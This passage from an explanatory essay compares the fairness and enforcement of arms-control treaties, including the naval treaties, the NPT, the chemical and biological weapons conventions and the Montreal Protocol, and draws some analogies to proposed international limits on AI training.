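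Naval politics explains the timing better. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how opposition grew within the naval staff during the 1920s. Its leader, Kanji Kato, had opposed the ratio from the start. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi overruled him in 1930 with the emperor's help, but a gunman shot Hamaguchi that November and he later died. The Depression then discredited the civilian politicians who had defended the treaties and tight budgets. Naval officers murdered another prime minister in May 1932, and in 1933 and 1934 the navy minister forced out the senior officers who supported the treaties.

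Others put more weight on events in China. Japan's army seized Manchuria in September 1931, breaching a treaty on China that Japan had signed on the same day as the naval treaty. Goldstein and Maurer say this exposed how flimsy the Washington agreements were. The seizure also helps explain why the other side would not compromise, since Davis cited the situation in the Far East when he refused any change that would weaken American security. By 1936 it seemed reckless to make a concession that might have seemed generous in 1930. Governments had also come to see building warships as a way out of the Depression.

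These explanations are compatible. The ratio was just as unequal in 1922 as in 1934, so its inequality cannot by itself explain why Japan left when it did. But it gave Kato's faction a grievance that the public could easily understand, and it left the treaty's defenders arguing for a visibly lower rank after the benefits they had promised had stopped. Other naval powers also disliked the system. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the Senate that every naval power at the second London conference except Britain and the United States had refused to renew the ratios.

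## What did dividing states into two nuclear classes achieve?

The naval treaties ranked each power on a scale. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is instead a two-class treaty, meaning one that gives different duties to two defined groups of members. Five states may keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate about giving them up, and every other member promises never to have any. Almost every country has joined. Governments settled on this design after an attempt to write one rule for everyone had failed.

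### The universal plans of 1946

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and license the rest. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), required the system of control and punishment to be working before the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No state would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

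Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order. His draft convention, which he quoted again at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), gave states three months to destroy all their atomic weapons. He argued that inspection made sense only once there was a ban to enforce. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow called this a disingenuous attempt to obscure the real issue of inspection.

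Baruch's and Gromyko's plans would both have ended with the same rule for everyone, but they distributed the risks along the way very differently. Only the United States had bombs in 1946. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed it before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to outsiders while the Americans still had their bombs. If the deal had collapsed at that stage, only the Americans would have known how to make more.

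The Soviet position shifted slightly. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November, but they would operate within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. At the end of December, the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Council kept the plan from going further.

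A better sequence of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

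### The bargain, article by article

By 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested bombs. China's test surprised both superpowers and led them to work together on a treaty, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay by Danny Bressler for CSIS, a Washington think tank. This time they did not try to remove the existing arsenals first. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists 21 abstentions, including those of India, France, Argentina and Brazil.

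The table summarises the duties in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office.

| Subject | Five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | No ban on having them, but they may not transfer them or help others to get them | May not make, acquire or receive them |
| Inspection (Article III) | None required | Covers all nuclear material in peaceful use |
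| Peaceful technology (Article IV) | Equal right to use it | Equal right to use it |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | Must negotiate in good faith | Must negotiate in good faith |
| Amendments (Article VIII) | Each has a veto | A veto only while on the IAEA's board |
| Withdrawal (Article X) | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature 18 months after that date, so no government could qualify by rushing a test. The article doesn't name any countries, but only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met the definition, and no other country can. A state that tested later can join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. Grandfathering existing AI models would similarly create a group that no one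 could join later.

Article III requires the non-nuclear members to accept "safeguards", under which IAEA inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, though they have since volunteered some civilian sites. In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, the other members get help with nuclear power and research. Proposals for an "NPT for AI" borrow this exchange. Article V also promised the non-nuclear members nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, at a price that excluded research costs, but nobody ever used the provision.

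Article VI obliges every member to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on nuclear disarmament and on ending the arms race "at an early date". Like the Versailles preamble, it sets no figures or deadlines, but it does impose a binding duty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must conclude such negotiations as well as start them.

The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear states gave up their best chance to bargain, because with a series of fixed extensions they could have asked for progress on disarmament each time.

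### Who joined, who disarmed and who stayed out

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four countries had them then, and nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

Some members gave up weapons to join. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before joining in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia by 1996 and joined as non-nuclear states. Argentina had called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, but it joined in the 1990s, as did Brazil. Ukraine's case has since become a warning to others, because Russia invaded it twice after promising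 in 1994, along with Britain and the United States, to respect its borders.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it when they built their weapons. North Korea joined in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it owed only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but the inspectors have not returned.

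Other members cheated while still in the treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for one bomb. Until then, the agency had mostly checked sites that governments declared. It now also looks for undeclared sites, and a voluntary agreement called the Additional Protocol, which 133 countries had concluded by the time of the CSIS essay, gives it wider access. Non-nuclear members have therefore accepted more inspection since 1970, while the treaty still doesn't require any inspection of the five nuclear-weapon states.

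### How much did the treaty itself cause?

Sceptics say that most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never wanted a bomb and joined because they gave up nothing by doing so. On that view, the treaty sorted countries by intentions they already had. The number of members isn't enough to test this claim, because it includes both countries that never wanted weapons and any that wanted them but gave up under pressure. Governments also have good reason to hide any interest in weapons.

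CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Bressler's second essay, covers 13 statistical studies. Six found that membership went with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful attempt, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, worked in steps:

- They estimated how likely each country was to join, given its characteristics in a particular year.
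- They paired members with non-members that were otherwise similar.
- They compared how often the two groups pursued nuclear weapons.

The estimated chance of pursuing a bomb in a given year was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. If those rates held for 20 years, about 20 per cent of members would pursue a bomb at some point, compared with about 75 per cent of non-members. The matching could have missed a factor that made governments both stay out and want a bomb, but its effect would have to be large to reverse the result.

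Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty exposed much of what Iran and North Korea were hiding, and gave other governments grounds to impose sanctions. A member that wants a bomb must either deceive inspectors or throw them out, and both are risky. So the treaty probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, though no one can say by how much.

American and Soviet pressure also helped. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded, each holding back its own allies and clients. But the treaty survived the end of the Cold War, and France and China joined in 1992, so collusion can't be the whole explanation.

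### India's charge of nuclear apartheid

India had called for a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965 and refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. It set off its first nuclear device in 1974 and carried out five more tests in May 1998. That autumn, in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to the prime minister, asked American readers why nuclear deterrence should be safe in Western hands but dangerous in Indian ones. In his view, the treaty's 1995 extension had made the five arsenals permanently legitimate. He also pointed out that many states without bombs were protected by an American guarantee, while India, which had fought China in 1962, had none. He wrote that India would accept only disarmament for all or equal security for all.

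Singh also made a legal argument against the 1996 nuclear test ban. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states, including India, have ratified it, and he said this imposed obligations on a country without its consent. This argument is weak, because the clause put political pressure on India but created no legal duty, and it allowed India to keep the ban from taking effect for anyone.

Singh's complaint about the NPT is much harder to answer. The treaty separates the five nuclear-weapon states from the rest by the date of a test, not by any measure of responsible behaviour. Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States after India's tests, writes in a 2016 Brookings account that the tests grew out of long-standing differences over the rules.

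But unfairness may not have been the main motive. A commentary in the magazine Himal Southasian dismissed the talk of apartheid as an excuse unrelated to the decision to test. Singh himself gave as much space to China's weapons and its help to Pakistan as to the treaty's inequality. As with Japan's naval ratio, the grievance was real, and it made it easier to defend a decision that had other causes.

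Defenders of the treaty can concede that the cut-off date was arbitrary, but they argue that any later date would have let in more nuclear states, which would have been worse for everyone, including the countries left out. The Arms Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* warns that keeping the weapons from terrorists would be much harder in a world with many nuclear powers. The number of possible confrontations also rises quickly, since nine nuclear states form 36 pairs and the 25 that Kennedy feared would have formed 300. Pakistan tested its own bombs within three weeks of India's first 1998 test, although its programme had begun long before.

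This argument also explains why so many states accepted the lower rank. Most of them worried more about a neighbour than about the five, and the treaty bound the neighbour by the same rule. Argentina gained more from Brazil's promise than it lost by being unequal to France. Graham and Shaw (1998) say a shared belief that more nuclear states would be dangerous helped win the treaty's indefinite extension at the 1995 conference, where one of them led the American effort. But the argument only justifies stopping the spread, not letting the five keep their weapons for good. The more they treat the arrangement as permanent, the stronger India's charge becomes.

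### The waiver of 2008

The nuclear device India tested in 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body that decides by consensus. In 1992 its members agreed to sell nuclear material and reactors to a country outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states only if that country put all its nuclear activities under IAEA inspection. India would not open its weapons plants to inspectors, so the rule largely shut it out of this trade.

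On 6 September 2008, after strong American pressure, the group's 45 members exempted India by name. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and continue its pause in testing. It could then buy fuel and reactors abroad while it went on making bombs.

This gave India a better deal than any non-nuclear member of the NPT had. Brazil and South Africa had renounced weapons and opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors to get the same access to nuclear trade. Supporters said that India was never going to disarm, had not spread weapons technology, and would now have more of its nuclear industry under inspection. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons, and that the waiver rewarded a country for staying out of the treaty.

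Pakistan asked for treatment similar to India's and did not get it. China sold it reactors anyway, claiming that they were grandfathered under an agreement made before China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. India still lacks full equality. China has led the opposition to its joining the group, and the NPT does not count it as a nuclear-weapon state.

### One rule for everyone

Many non-nuclear states lost patience with Article VI and wrote a treaty without the two classes. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids every member to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for it, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states did not take part.

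The drafters dealt with the 1946 dispute by giving nuclear-armed states two ways to join. A state can destroy its weapons before joining and have inspectors confirm this afterward, or it can join first, take its weapons out of service immediately and destroy them on an agreed timetable. The members later set a ten-year limit for that timetable.

The treaty took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 members. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither has any NATO country, whereas the bans on biological and chemical weapons attracted major possessors. The treaty applies the same rule to every member, but nearly all of them had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. Supporters hope it will make the weapons shameful even for states outside it, but so far it has not led to the removal of any warheads.

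### A special limit on Iran

Iran belongs to the NPT as a non-nuclear state. Such states may enrich uranium for fuel without numerical limits, provided that inspectors can watch. After hiding nuclear work for years, Iran agreed to stricter terms with six powers and the European Union in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015. For 15 years it was to enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. For ten years it was to run only about 5,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

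In exchange, Iran got relief from sanctions and a promise that, once it had carried out the deal, the others would treat its programme like that of any other non-nuclear member. Critics objected that Iran could legally build a much larger programme once the limits expired. But permanent limits on Iran alone would have been close to those placed on Germany at Versailles, and Iran was unlikely to agree to them.

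The deal also reversed the effect of the veto, which Baruch and Gromyko had disagreed about. If any participant reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's allies could not stop the sanctions from returning.

Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium before the main sanctions ended in January 2016, and inspectors repeatedly reported that it was within the deal's limits. In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect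 in late September, three weeks before the Security Council was due to end its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran, Russia and China called that step invalid. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second war against Iran.

Iran therefore never received the ordinary treatment it was promised. Its own record of concealment is part of the reason. But the deal broke down when the United States, its strongest member, left while Iran was complying, and Iran had no way to penalize the United States for leaving. A state that accepts a special limit in return for later equality takes the same risk.

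### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities.

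Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that such conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Following that advice might have produced an agreed document this time, but it would have offered the non-nuclear states very little. The five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The final draft no longer called for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in February. It also no longer included the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

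The five nuclear-weapon states can point to some disarmament. The world had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), down from around 70,000 in the 1980s. Most of the reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War. But the trend no longer supports their case, since Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes a faster Chinese build-up and a planned French expansion. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* says that none of the five can credibly claim to comply with Article VI.

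They also disagree about which of them should act first. The United States proposed talks among all five, arguing that they all have duties under Article VI. China refused, saying the United States was trying to shift responsibilities that belong first to the country with the largest arsenal.

The treaty stays in force whether or not a review conference succeeds, and it continued after earlier conferences failed. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found in November that members were still divided over all three areas of the treaty, which are disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use. The failed draft would at least have had the five nuclear-weapon states discuss their national reports in person with the other members at the next conference, in 2031.

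## Do the bans on biological and chemical weapons bind every member alike?

Unlike the NPT, the treaties on biological and chemical weapons let no member keep an arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and almost every state has joined both. Every member that had such weapons had to destroy them.

### Banning a purpose

Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but manufacturers now use it to make plastics, so the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not simply ban toxic chemicals. In the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), Article II treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and riot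 control. The type and quantity must also fit the purpose, so a government can't keep 500 tonnes of sarin for research. India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC) explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that this second test guards against abuse of the first.

The older treaty has a similar rule. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, members may not have germs or toxins of types and in quantities that lack a peaceful justification. The treaty sets no numerical limits, so each government judges for itself what amount is justified.

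The chemical treaty sets numerical limits for the most dangerous substances, which it lists in Schedule 1. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, each member may hold no more than one tonne of them in total and must make most of its supply at a single small plant, in vessels of no more than 100 litres. China and Kiribati have the same one-tonne limit. Few countries mind, because these chemicals have hardly any peaceful uses. By contrast, a common ceiling on training compute would restrict something companies very much want to do.

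### Declarations and inspections at private plants

Most of the daily work under the treaty concerns ordinary companies. The table gives the yearly quantities at which a site must make a declaration and those at which inspectors may visit. The figures come from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, the British government's guide for companies.

| Class of chemical | Declaration | Routine inspection |
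|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: weapon ingredients and toxic chemicals with some commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals such as phosgene that industry makes in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Like a compute cap, the chemical weapons treaty reaches companies only through national law. Kiribati has almost no chemical industry, but its 2006 act repeats the treaty's list of permitted purposes (PacLII). India's 2000 act also covers the foreign branches of Indian companies, so a company can't escape it by moving the work abroad (Indian Kanoon).

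The burden of the chemical weapons ban depends on how much industry a country has. In 2025 inspectors made 200 industry visits in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), so about four-fifths of the 193 members had none. Britain contacts about 350 organisations a year to collect its declarations, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), but it had only three industry inspections in 2025.

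A limit on inspections favours plants in the largest chemical industries. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals combined, the treaty text from the OPCW allows each country no more than this number a year:

inspections ≤ 3 + 5% of declared sites, or 20 if that is lower

A country with 40 declared sites can receive five inspections, or one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 can receive 20, or one for every 50. Under the same rule, inspectors can therefore visit a plant in the country with fewer sites about six times as often. The limit keeps costs down but leaves more plants unchecked in the countries with the most capacity to make weapons.

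Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, military or civilian. The treaty text in the University of Oslo's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1993) requires only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous request only with 31 votes, and neither country involved takes part in the decision, so no state has a veto. This arrangement is much more equal than the NPT's, which exempts five states from inspection.

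However, no member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear retaliation, or that an inspection would find nothing and make a cheating state appear compliant. The United States also weakened the procedure with its 1998 implementing law, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The treaty contains no such exception, and if every member passed a similar law, challenge inspections would be voluntary.

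### Late destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention required states with chemical weapons to destroy them at their own expense by April 2007, ten years after it took effect. They had to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20 per cent within five and 45 per cent within seven. Equal percentage cuts let the state with the largest stock keep its lead, but here only until the final deadline, when every state had to have destroyed its whole stock.

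The treaty allowed an extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia, which held over 90 per cent of the declared stocks, took it and still missed the new deadline of April 2012. Both had found destruction slower and more expensive than they expected, and some American communities opposed burning the chemicals nearby. In 2011 the members voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let countries that missed the deadline continue destroying their stocks under closer reporting. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, when the OPCW confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 declared tonnes, according to Swissinfo's *Diplomática suiza Sabrina Dallafior sustituirá al español Fernando Arias*.

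The members were probably right to be patient, since nobody could make the work go much faster and both countries kept destroying weapons under inspection. But both countries are powerful, and they missed a legal deadline by five and eleven years without a penalty. It is hard to know whether the members would have been as patient with a weaker state.

Some general clauses also affect only particular countries. Members need not declare weapons that they buried before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985, which helps only countries that once had such weapons. Another clause requires members to destroy weapons they abandoned on another member's territory. It applies mainly to Japan, which left large numbers in China during the Second World War. The OPCW reports that Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far by the end of January 2026. The clause affects Japan because of something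 Japan did, which makes it easier to defend than a clause that depends on what a country happens to own.

### Seats for large chemical industries

Every member has one vote in the OPCW's annual conference, but the Executive Council oversees compliance between conferences. *Article VIII*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, divides the council's seats by region. In each region, some seats should "as a rule" go to the countries with the largest chemical industries.

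| Region | Seats | Seats meant for the largest industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 10 | 5 |
| Asia or Latin America, in turn | 1 | 0 |

The formula gives ten seats to about 30 Western states and nine to more than 50 African ones. Substantive decisions need 28 votes, so the 16 industry seats could block one if they voted together but could not pass one alone. Supporters can argue that countries whose companies receive most of the inspections should have more say in running the system. Unlike the UN Charter's list of permanent members, the formula can also adjust as industry moves between countries. *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks for a fairer geographical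 balance and a full say for developing countries.

The words "as a rule" have not guaranteed Russia a seat on the Council. Its ambassador says Russia has Eastern Europe's largest chemical industry and 37 per cent of the region's inspectable sites, according to *OPCW struck by political segregation*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Yet on 24 November 2026 Russia lost its fourth Council election in a row, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111. Russia calls this political segregation. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, replies that a country using banned chemicals in war cannot oversee the ban. The members have in effect added good conduct to the written criterion. That may be sensible, but it means a country with a large chemical industry is sure of a seat only while most other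 members approve of it.

Money also gives some members more influence. Members fund the OPCW according to their wealth, and the United States pays the most. By October 2026 it had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution for the year, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said operational activities would pause in December. A member loses its vote only when it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two full years, so the United States could disrupt inspections by withholding payment and still keep its vote.

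### The Australia Group

Some members also face export restrictions that other members do not. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and it emerged that Western companies had supplied many of the ingredients. The following year Australia brought the exporting countries together in what became the Australia Group, which now includes 42 countries and the European Union. They agree on lists of chemicals, germs and equipment that need an export licence and tell one another when they refuse a licence, but each government makes its own licensing decisions.

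Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and China have long objected to the group's controls, arguing that a country that has renounced these weapons and accepts inspections should be able to trade freely with other members. They can point to Article VI of the chemical treaty, which says its industry rules must not hamper members' economic or technological development, and to Article XI, which forbids trade restrictions incompatible with the treaty. Iran has a particular grievance because it was the victim of the attacks that led to the group's creation. In 1992, while the treaty was still under negotiation, Australia's delegate also said the group would review its controls with the aim of removing them for treaty members that fully complied, but the controls remain in place more than 30 years later.

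The group replies that both treaties also forbid members from helping anyone acquire these weapons, and that an exporter can't meet this duty without checking its customers. It says licensing covers a limited range of goods and rarely stops a legitimate sale. Syria's later conduct showed that membership of a treaty doesn't prove good faith.

That is a good argument for checking buyers, but it does not answer the charge of unequal treatment. An exporter can approve a sale to one country and refuse it to another with an equally clean inspection record, partly because of intelligence that neither country may see. India objected to such supplier groups for decades and then joined this one in 2018, so new members can join, but the existing members decide whom to admit. A compute treaty could leave a similar grievance if some members still could not buy advanced chips.

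### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons equally for all members but has no body to inspect them. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Council's five permanent members, which have the greatest means to cheat, are also the best protected because they can veto such an investigation.

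The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and drug factories. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and the United States had no right to send inspectors. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

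The United States had ended its own offensive biological programme in 1969, so it had no biological weapons, while the Soviet Union, which had made the same promise, kept a secret arsenal.

Inspections might not have prevented this, because a factory can grow anthrax in the same tanks it uses for vaccines, and a dangerous amount takes up very little room. The United States gave similar reasons in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection agreement that had taken more than six years to negotiate, and the treaty still has no inspectors. The United States said the proposed inspections would not catch cheats but could expose commercial secrets and defensive research.

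### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in autumn 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed about 1,400 people. The convention requires late joiners to destroy their weapons as soon as possible, and its Executive Council gave Syria until mid-2014. Other countries shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and paid most of the cost, although the convention requires countries that possess chemical weapons to pay for destroying them.

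President Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared its whole chemical weapons program, and its forces went on using chlorine and sarin. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights (Estado de Minas, *Opaq pede mais transparência a Síria e Rússia*, 2021). This had little effect on Assad, whose ally Russia could veto stronger measures in the Security Council. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The OPCW reports that by March 2026 inspectors had resolved only 7 of the 26 problems they had identified in Syria's declarations, and that more than 100 places might still need a visit.

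The inspectors did not stop the attacks, but they removed most of the declared stockpile and documented what Syria was hiding. The Soviet programme stayed secret for far longer.

Enforcement also became less equal. In 2018 the members voted to have OPCW investigators identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. That mandate covers no other country. Inspectors have confirmed that samples from the battlefield in Ukraine contained a riot-control agent, which is illegal to use as a weapon in war, but they have no authority to name the side that used it. The members would have to approve such investigations case by case, so approval would depend on how many allies the accused state has among them.

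### Why could the possessors accept equal rules?

The major powers did not think they were giving up much by accepting the bans. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and cheap enough for much weaker countries to make, so an equal ban suited the strongest state. Chemical weapons were more useful, as Iraq had shown in its war against Iran, but modern armies had masks and protective suits, and the superpowers could rely on other weapons.

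The chemical treaty nearly had two classes of member. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed that the United States keep 2 per cent of its stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. Other governments objected that this would let possessors stay armed while everyone else disarmed. Bush dropped the proposal in May 1991, and negotiators finished the treaty the next year. It let no member keep a reserve, so other states had no grounds for the complaint India made about the NPT.

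Governments and companies value frontier AI far more than the major powers valued nerve gas by 1991. A ban based on purpose would also be hard to apply to training. Inspectors can tell a shell full of phosgene from a tank of it at a plastics factory, but a single training run can produce a model that helps design both medicines and weapons. The chemical treaty's limit on quantities would be the easiest part to apply to AI training, but it would also burden developers the most.

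## How have treaties kept non-members from undercutting the rules?

The biological and chemical bans cost most members little, so few governments had much to gain by staying out. A limit on a profitable activity is different, because it raises costs for the countries that accept it and business can move to those that don't. Economists call this leakage:

leakage = increase outside the treaty ÷ cut inside the treaty

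If members cut production of a chemical by 100 tonnes and outsiders respond by making 40 tonnes more, leakage is 40 per cent. The members pay for the whole cut, get 60 per cent of the benefit and lose customers to foreign rivals. A cap on AI training would similarly tempt developers to stay outside it, where they could sell more capable models than members could. Escalator clauses in the naval treaties let members match an outsider's shipbuilding but did little to deter it. Later agreements made staying out more expensive, joining cheaper, or both.

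### The ozone treaty's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and they do the same harm wherever they escape. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut production and consumption on a fixed timetable. The economist Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that limiting consumption as well as production helps to reduce leakage. The treaty defines consumption as:

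consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that closes its CFC factories and imports the same amount has therefore not reduced its consumption at all.

The treaty also restricts trade with non-members. Under the current text of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also had to ban imports of listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stop subsidising exports of equipment that would help non-members make the chemicals. The drafters considered a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but Barrett reports that experts found this was not feasible. A ban on products made with the help of an oversized AI model would be at least as hard to apply.

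In the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4*, the export ban applied only to developing countries. Richer members could keep exporting to non-members, but those exports counted towards their own consumption limits. The ban was later extended to all members.

They also added a rule for members that reject an amendment. Such a member keeps its older obligation, as under general treaty law, but the others must treat it as a non-party when they trade in the chemical the amendment covers. For chemicals already covered by the treaty, members can tighten the limits by a vote that binds all of them, including those who voted against. By 1998 they had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times.

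### More time and money for poorer countries

Rich countries had used most of the world's CFCs, and under an identical deadline poorer ones would have had to give up refrigeration they had barely begun to enjoy. UNEP's *Article 5* gives a developing country ten extra years for the main controls if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person. Schedules added later also start late for developing countries but still end in deep cuts. For HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs but also damage ozone, developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2013 and cut it by 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025. They must reach zero in 2030, apart from small amounts for uses such as servicing old equipment.

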